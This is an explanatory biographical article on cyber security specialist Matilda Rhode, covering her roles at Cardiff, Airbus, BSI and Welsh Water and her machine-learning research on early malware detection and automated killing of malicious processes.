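# Matilda Rhode's career in malware detection and AI standards

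## Her career from Cardiff to Airbus, BSI and Welsh Water

Matilda Rhode is a British cyber security specialist. She has researched how to detect malware (software written to harm a computer or its user) automatically, and has since argued publicly for voluntary standards in artificial intelligence. She took a doctorate at Cardiff University, managed an innovation team at the European aircraft maker Airbus, and then led on AI and cyber security at the British Standards Institution (BSI). Her latest known post is Security Vulnerability Manager at Dŵr Cymru Welsh Water, which provides water and sewerage services to most of Wales.

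Rhode has left BSI, where event reports and interviews from 2023 and 2024 describe her as sector lead for AI and cyber security. She lists BSI among her previous employers in *Matilda Rhode*, her profile page at the Cyber Security Body of Knowledge (CyBOK), a free reference work written by experts.

The public record of her career consists mostly of affiliations on papers and job titles on slides. Each shows where she worked at about that time, but not when she started or left. Most of her career dates can therefore only be given in the form "by" a certain date.

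### Social science, then a doctorate at Cardiff

Rhode's first degree was in social science, according to her CyBOK profile, which doesn't give the university or the year. She calls her academic background "mixed", so she may have other qualifications between that degree and her doctorate. She has kept some of her interest in social science. Along with data and automation, her listed interests include the human side of security, especially what motivates users, developers and attackers.

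By 2017 Rhode was at Cardiff University's School of Computer Science and Informatics, the affiliation given in her first malware paper, *Early-Stage Malware Prediction Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (Rhode, Burnap and Jones, 2017). Her doctoral thesis, *Racing Demons* (Rhode, 2021), followed in August 2021. In its acknowledgements she thanks Professor Omer Rana, who became her second supervisor, for encouraging her to apply for the PhD. Her first supervisor was Professor Pete Burnap, a co-author on all her main malware papers.

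Airbus and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public body that funds British research, paid for the work. *Intercepting cyber-attacks using bespoke predictive AI for Airbus*, a case study Cardiff University wrote for the UK's 2021 assessment of university research, describes a joint research centre that opened in October 2017 after Airbus invested £1.12 million. The company also funded two PhD studentships and a secondment for Burnap that ran over several years. Cardiff does not name the two students, but Rhode may well have been one of them, given that Airbus helped fund her work.

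Kevin Jones, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, worked at Airbus and later became its chief information security officer. Rhode thanks him and his colleague Adam Wedgbury for reading her drafts, and the company's Cyber Innovation Team for acting as a sounding board for several years. By the time she finished, she knew Airbus's security staff well.

Cardiff University lists five publications by Rhode from 2018 to 2021. They are her thesis, three papers that share its material, and a paper with Eirini Anthi and others on attacks against the machine-learning defences of industrial control systems. Rhode's own list in the thesis also includes a 2021 paper with Marques and Gashi on combining different neural networks to detect malware better.

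### Static and dynamic analysis

Rhode's doctorate examined how to tell malware from harmless software without a person inspecting each file. There are too many files to inspect by hand. VirusTotal, a free service that checks files with around 60 antivirus engines, received about 935,000 new files on a single day in December 2017.

Static analysis means judging a program from its code or file contents without running it. The traditional form compares a file with signatures, which are fragments of known malicious code. This is fast, takes little computing power and works well on malware already catalogued, but it works badly on anything new. An attacker can also rewrite old malware, or pad it with junk code, so that it no longer matches the signature but does the same harm.

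Dynamic analysis means judging a program from what it does while it runs. Analysts usually run the suspect file in a sandbox, an emulated computer cut off from the network, and record its behaviour. They may log the program's requests to the operating system or machine metrics such as processor use, memory use and network traffic. Behaviour is harder to disguise than code because malware has to act to achieve its aim.

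Dynamic analysis is slow. Rhode and colleagues found that earlier studies that reported a recording time used a median of five minutes per file. That is a long wait for someone opening an attachment, and malware running on a real computer has probably done its damage by then. Some malware also stays inactive in a sandbox. If it waits for a particular date, it looks harmless on any other day. Rhode gives the example of Shamoon, which attackers used against the Saudi oil company Aramco during Ramadan. Her thesis favours dynamic analysis and tries to overcome this delay, first by using only a few seconds of activity and then by stopping malicious programs on a computer in normal use.

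### How a detector learns, and how to score it

Whatever data it uses, a detector needs a rule that turns measurements into a verdict. People can write such rules by hand, but they have to keep rewriting them as malware changes. Rhode mostly used supervised learning, a form of machine learning that she later explained to general readers in *AI for Security* (Rhode, 2023), a guide for CyBOK.

The researcher starts with programs already labelled malicious or benign and represents each one as a set of numbers. A learning algorithm repeatedly predicts each program's label, compares the prediction with the true label, and adjusts the model's internal parameters to reduce the error. The researcher then freezes the parameters and tests the model on programs that were not used in training. A model that sorts programs into classes is called a classifier.

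The labels are a weak point, since good ones often need an expert's time. The choice of examples is another, because a classifier learns whatever separates malicious from benign samples in its training data, even if the difference has nothing to do with malice. Rhode and colleagues point to an earlier study in which all 250 benign samples came from one Windows system folder. Those files probably resemble one another far more than the software on a real computer does. A classifier could do well on that test by learning what Windows system files look like, and then misclassify an ordinary game or text editor.

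A malware detector's true positive rate is the share of malicious programs that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of benign programs that it flags. A detector can reach a perfect true positive rate by flagging everything, so neither rate is very informative without the other.

Nor does overall accuracy, if malware is rare. Suppose that a company's computers run 10,000 programs, 20 of them malicious, and that the detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. It catches 19 of the 20. It also flags 499 of the 9,980 benign programs, so only about one alarm in 27 is real. A useless detector that labelled every program benign would be right 99.8% of the time on the same computers. (The numbers are invented, but the proportions are not outlandish for an office network.)

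The rates also depend on what the researchers test. Saxe and Berlin, whose static detector Rhode and colleagues discuss, reported a true positive rate of 95.2%. The rate fell to 67.7% in a test closer to what antivirus products face, where they trained the detector only on files seen before a certain date and tested it on files that appeared later.

### Airbus

By 19 May 2022 Rhode was Head of Innovation and Scouting at Airbus. Cardiff University's *Scientists create new method to kill cyberattacks in less than a second* (2022) gives her that title. It is a news release about her study of process killing, the automatic stopping of programs that a detector has labelled malicious. The release describes her as "now" holding the post, which suggests that she took it up after doing the research, but it does not give a date. In her thesis she thanks "colleagues at Airbus", which she could have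 written as an employee or as a doctoral student funded by the company. It is not known when Airbus first employed her.

It is almost as hard to tell when she left Airbus. Her CyBOK guide, dated July 2023, lists her affiliation as Airbus, but she was at BSI by mid-September. Her slides on *AI for Security* (2023), from a presentation of the same guide, give her title as "Sector Lead – AI and Cyber Security, BSI", and the date in the file name is 18 September 2023. She may have changed jobs before the guide came out, since a guide of this kind takes months to write and review. Rhode later recalled that ChatGPT had only just gone live while she was working on it, which suggests the winter of 2022–23, so the Airbus affiliation could have been correct when she wrote the text but out of date when CyBOK published it.

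### BSI, and what a standard is

The move took her from building detection tools to helping organisations agree on good practice. In *The surprising role of voluntary standards in AI regulation*, Rhode (2024) defines standards as "voluntary codes of best practice, usually written by experts". An AI standard might cover how to test a system, check the quality of its data, or manage the risks.

Unlike standards, regulation is compulsory and applies only within the state or bloc that made it. A company can choose whether to follow a standard, unless a law or contract requires it to, and firms in many countries can adopt the same one. Regulation and standards often work together. Rhode's example is the European Union's AI Act, which sets requirements but leaves much of the practical detail to standards. A company will be able to use its conformity with those standards to show that it conforms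 to the Act.

BSI, the UK's national standards body, publishes British standards but does not make law. It brings together the committees of experts who write the standards, and it holds the UK's membership of the main international and European standards organisations, including the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) (BSI, 2025). International standards are developed through a slow process of consensus. National committees settle their positions, and international committees then negotiate a common text. Members of BSI's Consumer and Public Interest Network also sit on the committees, which are meant to include more than industry.

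Several sources place Rhode in the BSI job over the following year. IGF's *International multistakeholder cooperation for AI standards* (2023), the record of a session at the UN's Internet Governance Forum that October, describes her as "the AI and Cyber Security Sector Lead at BSI". She was there to introduce the AI Standards Hub, a British initiative that helps people find and use AI standards and take part in writing them. The latest of these sources, CyBOK's *Accessible, authoritative and reliable* (2024), is an interview from 19 September 2024 that gives her the same title and adds that she sat on CyBOK's Executive Board.

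### Her successor, and Welsh Water

By 21 May 2025, Laura May Bishop had the job. BSI listed her that day as its "Digital Sector Lead, AI & Cyber Security", responsible for supporting standards for the safe, secure and reliable use of AI and cyber systems. Bishop is a psychologist who studies how people interact with technology and how attackers exploit human weaknesses. Her career had been much like Rhode's, as she had led a programme on the human side of cyber security at Airbus and held an honorary research post at Cardiff. A July 2026 copy of the AI Standards Hub website still listed Bishop as sector lead and had no entry for Rhode among the BSI staff.

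If BSI has one such lead at a time, Rhode left the post between September 2024 and May 2025. Neither she nor BSI appears to have announced the change, and her reasons are not public.

Her CyBOK profile lists her next post, at Welsh Water. Managing vulnerabilities usually means finding flaws that an attacker could use to get into a system, deciding which are the most dangerous, and getting them fixed in time. Rhode does not describe her duties on the profile, but she names incident response and risk management as her main research interests. The page is undated, but stored copies come from July and September 2025, so she was at Welsh Water by September 2025 at the latest. As of December 2026, no newer public record of her employment has come to light, and she may have moved again.

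## Predicting malware from its first seconds of activity

By 2017 behavioural detectors regularly scored above 95% in published tests, yet antivirus products on people's computers rarely used them. Static analysis was easier to evade but much faster. In *Racing Demons*, Rhode investigated whether dynamic analysis had to be so slow. Earlier researchers had mostly chosen a recording time that suited the experiment or seemed long enough to capture the malware's activity. They had not asked how soon a malicious program starts to look different from a harmless one.

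Rhode and colleagues expected malicious activity to show early. Attackers have good reason to make malware start work at once, because a delay gives a detection system, an analyst or a crash more time to interrupt it. Rhode and colleagues tested this idea in an article published in the journal *Computers & Security* in 2018, which has 205 citations in Scopus, a database of academic papers.

### The method, step by step

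The researchers ran each file in a virtual machine (an emulated computer) with Windows 7, 8 GB of memory and a single processor core. It also had an office suite, a browser and a PDF reader in case the file produced documents that needed them. They restarted the machine between runs so every run began from the same conditions.

A script then recorded ten machine metrics once a second for 20 seconds. Two measured processor use, one for the operating system's own work and one for ordinary programs. Four measured network traffic, as packets and bytes sent and received. Two measured memory use, including swap, the disk space used as overflow memory. The last two were the number of running processes and the highest process ID, a number Windows gives each process when it starts. All ten covered the whole virtual machine, not just the suspect program.

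Most researchers instead recorded API calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system. Rhode and colleagues had practical reasons to avoid them. There can be hundreds or thousands of different calls, which makes a model slow to train, and the model cannot use a call that never occurred in training. Numerical measurements avoid this second problem because a model can compare new values with those in its training data. For example, a detector trained on programs that used 1,000 MB and 1,400 MB of memory can place one that uses 1,200 MB between them. Other researchers had also shown that attackers could mislead a neural network by manipulating API calls.

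The ten metrics come in very different units, so the next step was to normalise them. For each metric $i$ the researchers took the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of the training data, and replaced every reading $x_i$ with

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

A reading equal to the training average becomes 0, and one a standard deviation above it becomes 1. Scaling each metric to a fixed range from −1 to 1 would have squeezed the ordinary readings into a narrow band, because a few benign programs used enormous amounts of memory.

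The normalised readings went into a recurrent neural network, one second at a time. At each second $t$ the network computes an internal state $a_t$ from the new readings $x_t$ and its own previous state:

$$a_t = g(W x_t + U a_{t-1} + b)$$

Training adjusts the numbers in $W$, $U$ and $b$, while $g$ is a fixed non-linear function. $W$ sets how much each current reading counts, and $U$ how much the past counts. Including the past suits machine metrics because the network can use the direction and speed of a change as well as the level. For example, memory use that stays at 1,500 MB produces a different state from memory use that climbs there from 950 MB in three seconds, even though both end on the same reading.

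Simple recurrent networks are hard to train on long sequences because the correction for an error tends to vanish or explode as it passes back through many steps. Rhode and colleagues therefore used gated recurrent units, a variant with extra weights that control how much of the old state to keep. They chose the network's size and training settings by random search among several hundred million combinations. The best network had three layers and processed each recording both forwards and backwards, so that the opening seconds still influenced the final prediction.

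Finally, they combined three networks with different settings into an ensemble. Each network outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the ensemble takes the highest of the three and labels the file malicious if that number is above 0.5. Since one high output is enough, the ensemble should miss less malware than a single network but raise more false alarms.

### Accuracy by the second

The dataset held 2,286 malicious and 2,345 benign Windows programs. The benign ones included Windows system files and programs from download sites such as SourceForge, which are closer than system files to what antivirus software scans in practice. The researchers labelled a file malicious if at least five of VirusTotal's antivirus engines flagged it and benign if none did, and they dropped files flagged by one to four. They trained on files that VirusTotal first received before 11:15 on 10 October 2017 and tested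 on 522 later ones, 316 of them malicious.

| Seconds of activity | Single network: accuracy | False positive rate | Malware missed | Ensemble: accuracy | False positive rate | Malware missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 33% | 12% | 79.5% | 33.5% | 12.0% |
| 2 | 85% | 17% | 14% | 83.7% | 25.7% | 10.2% |
| 4 | 91% | 2% | 14% | 91.9% | 8.7% | 7.6% |
| 5 | 93% | 2% | 10% | 94.0% | 3.4% | 7.8% |
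| 9 | 95% | 2% | 7% | 96.0% | 4.4% | 3.7% |
| 19 | 96% | 3% | 5% | 96.3% | 4.2% | 3.3% |

Most of the ensemble's gain over the single network came in the first four or five seconds. The ensemble reached 96% accuracy at nine seconds, ten seconds sooner than the single network. As expected, it missed less malware but flagged more benign files as malicious.

Rhode and colleagues compared the single network with eight other algorithms. The network outperformed all of them on the later files after the first second or two of activity. The next best, gradient boosted decision trees (a sequence of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it), peaked at 92.6% after 20 seconds. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, peaked at 92.1%.

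The ranking was different on the training data. There the researchers split the data into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth and repeated this for each part, a method called ten-fold cross-validation. Boosted trees scored 95.8% and the recurrent network only 87.8%. Rhode and colleagues conclude that the trees had fitted the older files too closely and that the recurrent network had learned something more general. That may be right, but five of the nine algorithms, including the recurrent network, scored better on the newer files than in cross-validation. Newer malware is normally harder to detect, so this batch may have been fairly easy, and a single batch of 522 files is weak evidence for ranking algorithms.

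The saving in time was much larger than the loss in accuracy. Four seconds of recording gave 91% accuracy, compared with the 99.6% Huang and Stokes had reported with a private collection of 6.5 million files, apparently letting each program run to the end. Whether 91% is good enough depends on how rare malware is. The imaginary office network described earlier had 20 malicious programs among 10,000. With five seconds of recording, the ensemble would catch about 18 of them and also flag about 340 harmless programs, so only about one alarm in 20 would be real.

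### Unfamiliar malware and ransomware

A file that is new to VirusTotal may still be a slight variation on old malware. To simulate truly new malware, the researchers removed one malware family from the training data, trained a new network, and tested it on that family alone.

After one second, the networks detected 91% of viruses, 91% of backdoors and 93% of bots without having been trained on that type. They also detected roughly 90% or more of each of six narrower variants. Trojans, which pose as legitimate software, were the exception, with 11% detected after one second, 74% after five and 56% after ten. Rhode and colleagues suggest that the network had not been trained on the way Trojans get onto a computer, but could recognise some of what they do afterwards. They also point out that Trojans made up more than half of the malware, so removing them left much less to train on. The shortage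 of data may be the better explanation, since the network detected other unfamiliar families well.

The researchers tested ransomware separately because early detection matters most there. Once the files are encrypted, a victim without a backup may have no way to recover them except by paying. The researchers removed all ransomware from the training data and tested the network on 2,971 ransomware samples. It detected 94% of them after one second, but the rate fell to 78% by the ninth. When they added half of the samples to the training data, the network detected 99.9% of the rest after one second and more than 96% throughout the first ten seconds.

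These one-second figures overstate how well the network performs. The tests contained no benign files, so they give no false positive rate, and in the main test the network flagged a third of benign programs after one second. A detector that flags benign programs this often will also catch a lot of malware of any kind. In a further experiment, Rhode and colleagues set every metric except memory use and bytes received to its average value. The network trained without ransomware still detected 98.9% of it after one second. Without benign files in the test, it is impossible to tell whether that combination of memory use and bytes received is typical of ransomware or also common among harmless programs.

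### From the laboratory to an organisation's own files

In *LAB to SOC*, Rhode, Tuson and colleagues (2019) tested whether a company's security specialist choosing among published malware detection models should pick the one with the highest score. They trained models on public samples and then tried them on files from a commercial organisation. (A SOC is a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks.) The full results are in the third chapter of Rhode's thesis.

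She covered four file types: Windows programs, PDFs, Word documents and Excel spreadsheets. For each, she trained the three algorithms most common in earlier research: a neural network (here a simple, non-recurrent one), a random forest and a support vector machine, which looks for the best boundary between two classes. The main results list five sets of input data (counts of API calls, API calls in sequence, network totals, machine metrics and a combined set), although the captions in the thesis refer to six. With ten-fold cross-validation and some extra combinations, she trained more than 600 models.

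Because some of the test sets had far more benign files than malicious ones, or the reverse, Rhode scored the models by F1 instead of accuracy. The F1-score combines precision, the share of flagged files that really are malicious, with recall, which is another name for the true positive rate:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If two of four files are malicious, a detector that flags all four has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1-score is 2 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.67. A detector that flags nothing has the same accuracy, 50%, but it lets both malicious files through and its F1-score is 0. The thesis multiplies the scores by 100, as does the table below, which gives some of the results for Windows programs.

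| Input data and algorithm | Public test files | Organisation's files |
|---|---|---|
| Combined set, random forest | 85.3 | 71.8 |
| Counts of API calls, random forest | 81.4 | 65.2 |
| Machine metrics, neural network | 71.8 | 71.8 |
| Machine metrics and network data, random forest | 84 | 80 |
| Machine metrics and network data, neural network | 81 | 81 |

The random forest with the combined set scored highest in the laboratory, but its score fell by more than 13 points at the organisation. The neural network with machine metrics and network data scored four points lower in the laboratory, but its score did not fall at the organisation. The random forest's drop is worse than it looks, because 845 of the organisation's 1,717 programs were malicious, so a detector that flagged every file would have scored 66. The random forest trained on counts of API calls, the most popular kind of data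 in the field, did no better than such a detector.

Part of the reason is that 57 of the API calls in the organisation's data never occurred in the public data, so the models had learned nothing about them. The machine metrics had also changed a lot between the two collections, but the models that used them performed better. Rhode suspects that the cause is sparse data. Most API calls don't occur in any given second, so a model's input is mostly zeros, whereas every machine and network metric except the processor use of ordinary programs is above zero more than half of the time. She did not prove this and left it for future work.

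The winning combination's score of 81 may also be somewhat inflated, because Rhode tried the combination only after the first round of results and tested it on the same organisation's files.

No approach was consistently best for the other file types. Nearly all the models for PDFs scored above 97 on both collections. For Word documents, the random forest with the combined set fell from 98.2 to 41.4. One neural network for spreadsheets fell from 96.2 to 0, meaning it caught no malicious files. However, the organisation supplied only 92 malicious Word documents and 23 malicious spreadsheets. F1-scores can also hide changes in performance. On Word documents, one support vector machine's score fell only from 85.9 to 82.6, even though it missed much more malware, because it also raised far fewer false alarms.

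Rhode and colleagues call their results preliminary. They compared only two sources of files, and a different model might have performed best on files from another organisation. Rhode concludes that security teams need a way to test models on their own data, and may have to train them on it.

### The limits Rhode gives

Labelling is a weakness in all of this work. VirusTotal's verdicts change over time, and a file that no engine flags may be unrecognised malware. Rhode also counted adware as malicious, though some specialists consider it merely unwanted.

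If attackers knew that a detector watched only the first five seconds, they could also make their malware sleep or do something harmless until the time was up. All three networks in the ensemble relied most heavily on the operating system's processor use, so an attacker might try to manipulate that. Rhode and colleagues reply that plenty of malware would still not use such tricks, just as signatures remain useful even though attackers can evade them. But Rhode took the objection seriously enough to work next on detection on a computer in normal use.

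The third limit is that a model trained on one machine may misjudge programs on another, because a program that takes up all of a single-core processor might use 30% of a larger one. Rhode and her colleagues did not test this, but they proposed retraining the model on each new machine, which they thought would take a few hours.

### What later research found

The 2018 figures describe Windows 7 programs first seen between 2006 and 2017, and are best treated as historical results. Later work has confirmed the concern behind *LAB to SOC*, and the gap between detection in the lab and on real users' computers looks wider than Rhode measured. In *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested behavioural detectors on about a million recordings that an antivirus company had collected from customers' computers in 2018. With each detector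 set to a false positive rate of 1%, the detectors caught about 95% of malware in a sandbox. On the customers' computers, the best detector trained on sandbox recordings caught about 17%, and training on recordings from such computers raised this only to 49%.

They found several causes. On a real computer, simpler checks deal with the easy files first, so the behavioural detector gets only the hard ones. Allowing for this alone cut the sandbox score from 95% to about 60%. Malware also behaves differently from one computer to another. And because some malware shuts down when it detects a sandbox, the models had learned to treat very short recordings as a sign of malware, which they weren't on real computers. Even moving a model from one sandbox to another cut the share of malware it caught from 95% to at most 70%.

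Kaya and colleagues did not test Rhode's method itself, because they used logs of actions such as creating files and starting processes instead of machine metrics. They also changed more conditions than *LAB to SOC* did. Rhode appears to have run both collections of files in the same kind of virtual machine, so she measured the effect of different files but not of different computers.

Researchers still use machine metrics to detect malware. In *Towards Online Malware Detection using Process Resource Utilization Metrics*, Diamantopoulos, Natsos and Symeonidis (2026) used processor, memory, disk and network readings from computers infected with 104 malware samples that had appeared over ten years. They trained one model only on the first year's malware and updated another after each new example. The updated model did better on the later years, with an accuracy of about 78%, but this fell to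 about 65% when it received correct labels for only half of the malware. These results support Rhode's expectation that her networks would need regular retraining, but they also show how much accuracy depends on a steady supply of good labels.

The trade-off between time and coverage also remains. *Behavior-Centric Malware Classification with Fine-Grained Malicious Logic Localization* (2026) repeats the warning that a short sandbox run can miss behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026), dynamic analysis is the last and most resource-intensive stage, reserved for files that static checks have not settled. According to the same paper, dynamic analysis used alone often does worse than static analysis, which conflicts somewhat with Rhode's preference for it, but it can catch malware that the earlier stages miss. Other researchers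 are more interested in explaining a verdict than in reaching it quickly. The system in *What Malware Actually Does* (2026) records API calls, file changes and network traffic in a sandbox, and a language model then writes a report on what the program did.

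## Stopping malware on a working computer, and her research with Airbus

Rhode monitored each program for as long as it ran on the computer being protected, to catch malware that waits until a sandbox has stopped recording. But the malware then attacks a real computer, and people are usually too slow to intervene. Rhode cites a 2016 article reporting that some ransomware could encrypt an entire hard drive in 17 seconds. She therefore combined detection with process killing.

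The main account of this work is *Real-Time Malware Process Detection and Automated Process Killing* (Rhode, Burnap and Wedgbury, 2021). Rhode explains the reasoning more fully in the fifth chapter of her thesis.

### What changes when the computer is in use

A sandbox usually runs one suspect program at a time, so a detector can measure the whole machine and attribute anything unusual to that program. A working computer may run a browser, a spreadsheet and a piece of malware at once, and total processor use doesn't show which of them is causing unusual activity. The detector therefore has to judge each process (a running program or part of one) separately. A process can start others, called child processes, and in Rhode's system killing a process also ends its children.

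*Enhancing Enterprise Network Security* (2023), a later study of malware detection on company networks, gives a practical reason for working at the process level. Machine-level data can identify only the infected computer, while process-level data lets a defender shut down the malicious process and leave the rest running.

Errors also do more harm when a detector can kill processes. Rhode gives the example of a harmless program that runs for five minutes while a detector classifies it once a second. If 299 of the 300 classifications are right, the detector is 99.67% accurate, and averaging the results correctly identifies the program as benign. But if the one mistake comes after ten seconds, a detector that kills processes will close the program before making the remaining 290 classifications, and the user may lose work.

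The risk grows the longer a program stays open. Suppose that a detector wrongly flags a benign process with probability $p$ each second, and that its errors are independent. The chance that the process survives for $n$ seconds is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If the detector made one error in every 300 checks, it would kill about 63% of benign processes within five minutes. The true figure would probably be lower, because a process that looks suspicious one second often looks suspicious the next, so the errors would fall on fewer processes. Even so, a detector that works well in a sandbox could make a computer unusable.

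### Measuring and classifying each process

Once a second, the system took 26 readings from every process, including its processor and memory use, the data it read from and wrote to the disk, its network connections, and its number of child processes. Some versions added readings for the whole machine, which brought the total to 37.

The researchers labelled a process as malicious whenever malware had started it, even if the program itself was legitimate. For example, some malware opens Microsoft Excel to run a harmful macro. Killing Excel makes sense in that case, but the label also teaches the model that a fairly ordinary copy of Excel is malicious.

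The recurrent network had been the best algorithm in the sandbox but did less well here. When allowed to kill processes, it killed 92% of the malicious ones in the test set but also about 40% of the benign ones. It was also slower, taking about 28 milliseconds to classify 100 processes using the 26 readings, compared with 9 for a random forest and about 0.1 for a single decision tree. The random forest had the best F1-score for killing processes, 77.9, compared with 73.1 for the better of two recurrent networks.

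### From a prediction to a decision to kill

Rhode and colleagues tried three ways to make the decision more reliable. The simplest, alert filtering, leaves the classifier unchanged and waits for more than one alert before killing a process. One filter averages the last few predictions, and another counts alerts over the life of the process and kills the process when the count reaches a set number. In the example above, waiting for two alerts would cut the share of benign processes killed within five minutes from 63% to 26%.

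The filters also helped in practice. Without one, the random forest with 37 readings killed 33% of benign processes and 93% of malicious ones. Requiring two alerts before a kill lowered those figures to 18.5% and 88%. The researchers rejected averaging over a process's whole life because the damage would be done by the time the average was known. An attacker could also start with 50 seconds of harmless activity, and it would then take 50 seconds of malicious activity to outweigh it.

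They next tried reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards and penalties for its actions. They used a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-term value (the "Q-value") of each possible action. The model could either kill a process or leave it alone. If a decision affected six processes, for example, the model gained 6 points for a correct choice and lost 6 for a wrong one. In principle, such a model can learn that it is worth waiting another second for more evidence.

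It didn't work, and most versions ended up killing everything or nothing. The version in the main results killed only 27% of malicious processes but 44.5% of benign ones. Rhode and colleagues think the model killed processes too early during training, so it had few examples of what happened when they kept running. They suggest that rewards based on the damage prevented might work better.

The third method skips the trial and error. The researchers already knew which training processes were malicious, so they could calculate the value of killing each one directly:

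$$V = (2y-1)(1+N)(1+ye^{-t})$$

Here $y$ is 1 for malware and 0 for benign software, $N$ is the number of child processes, and $t$ is how many seconds the process has run when the system kills it. Killing a benign process with no children scores −1. Killing a malicious process scores 2 at the start, about 1.37 after one second and barely more than 1 after five. A regression model, which predicts a number instead of a class, learns to estimate $V$ from the readings, and the system kills any process whose estimate is above zero.

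The formula is quite tolerant of mistaken kills. If a process has a probability $p$ of being malicious, killing it has a positive expected value when $p(1+e^{-t})$ is greater than $1-p$. The probability must be above one in three for a new process and above about one in two for an older one. Few users would want their programs closed on those odds. Rhode weighted the two kinds of error almost equally because the harm from closing a program depends on who is using it and when, which is hard to put into a formula. The models that killed the fewest benign processes were all regression models, but they missed far more malware.

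In an earlier design, described in *Dual-task agent for run-time classification and killing of malicious processes*, Rhode, Burnap and Jones (2019) trained a recurrent network to produce two scores, one for whether a process was malicious and one that heavily penalised killing benign processes. The system killed a process if the sum of the scores passed a threshold. At a threshold of 1.3, it killed 39% of the malicious processes in the test set and 11% of the benign ones. Lowering the threshold to 1.0 raised those figures to 88% and 42%.

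### The ransomware test

For the 2021 study, the researchers set up a virtual machine with the most common specifications among ten best-selling laptops: 4 GB of memory, a dual-core processor and Windows 7. They ran each piece of malware alongside one to three benign programs, and then alongside more, up to 35. As many as 95 processes ran at once, not counting Windows's own. The largest earlier test they knew of, by Sun and colleagues, had used five programs. Software simulated a user by clicking and accepting dialogue boxes.

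The dataset held 3,604 benign programs and 2,792 malicious ones, and the test malware came from a more recent collection than the training malware. These recordings showed how many processes each model would kill, but not whether it would kill them in time. To find out, the researchers ran 22 ransomware samples for 30 seconds each, with and without process killing, and counted the damaged files. In the table, the first two columns of results come from the recordings and the last two from the live test. AdaBoost, like gradient boosting, combines many simple models.

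| Model | Benign processes killed | Malicious processes killed | Files damaged by ransomware | Files saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No process killing | – | – | 19,997 | – |
| Decision tree, average of last two predictions | 33.8% | 88.4% | 3 | 99.98% |
| Random forest, two alerts | 18.5% | 88.0% | 1,464 | 92.7% |
| Gradient boosted regression, four alerts | 5.0% | 56.0% | 15,432 | 22.8% |
| AdaBoost regression | 2.1% | 8.4% | 20,578 | 0% |

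The much-quoted figure of 92% of files saved comes from the random forest. Rhode and colleagues considered it the most plausible of the four models, because the decision tree saved almost all files but killed a third of benign processes. Elsewhere in the paper, they suggest that the AdaBoost model may be the most viable because it rarely disturbs the user. But it detected only two of the 22 ransomware samples, and slightly more files were damaged with it than with no protection, probably because run lengths varied a little.

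The researchers tested only 22 samples, and chose ones that began encrypting within seconds and needed no internet connection. The result may not hold for slower ransomware, and it doesn't measure the harm prevented from spyware or other malware. The 2019 version, tested on 155 samples that began changing files within 30 seconds, saved only 50% of the files. The later system looks much better, but some of the difference may come from the choice of samples.

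In the paper, 0.3 seconds is the average time for one round of collecting readings, classifying processes and killing those flagged, with 65 processes running. Cardiff University presented it as the average time to wipe out a piece of malware. But the random forest needs two alerts, and the readings are a second apart, so malware will normally run for more than a second before the system can kill it. Some samples also locked up the computer's memory, which stopped the system from collecting data for tens of seconds.

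### How many legitimate programs would close

In their abstract, Rhode and colleagues report a false positive rate of 14% alongside the 92% of files saved. In their detailed results, the random forest that saved those files had a false positive rate of 18.5%. A stricter version that needed four alerts had a rate of 14.6%, but they don't report testing it on ransomware.

Suppose someone has 35 legitimate programs open, each with one process. At a false-positive rate of 18.5%, the system would close six or seven of them (35 × 0.185 ≈ 6.5). At 14%, it would close about five. If a 36th program were malware, the system would have an 88% chance of closing it. On an uninfected computer, which is the normal case, every program it closed would be legitimate.

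People mostly use the same programs every day, and a company could train the system on those programs. On benign processes from the same pool as the training data, the random forest's false positive rate was only 5%, or about two programs out of 35. But alerts in this system never expire, so a program that stays open all day has many chances to trigger a second one.

The researchers' models killed the sandbox software's agent, a legitimate process that passed data out of the virtual machine, so the researchers had to write an exception for it. They warn that an attacker might trigger process killing to shut down legitimate software, although this could at least alert the user that something was wrong.

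### Was it the first?

Cardiff University called the study the first demonstration of a method that could both detect and kill malware in real time. In the paper, Rhode and colleagues claim more narrowly that theirs was the first general malware detection model shown to reduce damage in this way. They cite earlier work that had done parts of the same job. Sun and colleagues had killed malicious processes automatically, but took five minutes to reach 87% accuracy and did not measure the damage prevented. Scaife and colleagues had blocked all 492 ransomware samples in their test, with less than a third of the user's files lost each time, but their detector worked only on ransomware.

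Companies could also already buy endpoint detection and response (EDR) products, which monitor computers for attacks and help to contain them. Cardiff University objected that these products had to send data to administrators before anyone could respond. That is not true of every such service today. The security company Expel offers to kill processes automatically through a customer's EDR software, typically after a high-confidence alert such as a match with known malware. Expel's page is undated, so it doesn't show whether such a service was on sale in 2021. *AI-Powered Algorithms for the Prevention and Detection of Computer Malware Infections* (2026) describes automatic quarantine of suspicious files and processes, along with a detailed report to the security team, as increasingly required for real-time defence.

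In the university's news release, Rhode was more cautious than the headline, saying that the team "still have some way to go in terms of improving the accuracy" before anyone could use the system. She and her colleagues also wrote in their paper that the false positive rate was too high. They thought that more detailed labels for individual processes might help, as might anomaly detection, which looks for departures from a computer's normal activity.

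### The work with Airbus

Airbus helped fund this research and supplied co-authors. Kevin Jones was the third author of the 2019 paper. In the 2021 version, his colleague Adam Wedgbury replaced him, and Rhode listed both Airbus and Cardiff as her affiliations.

She later managed an "industry cyber innovation team", according to CyBOK's interview with her, and used CyBOK to understand the team's specialisms. The interview doesn't name the company, but it was probably Airbus, given her title there, Head of Innovation and Scouting.

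Cardiff University wrote that the researchers had developed the process-killing system "in collaboration with Airbus", but neither the news release nor the paper reports that the company used it. Given the false positive rate, Airbus is unlikely to have deployed this version on its employees' computers.

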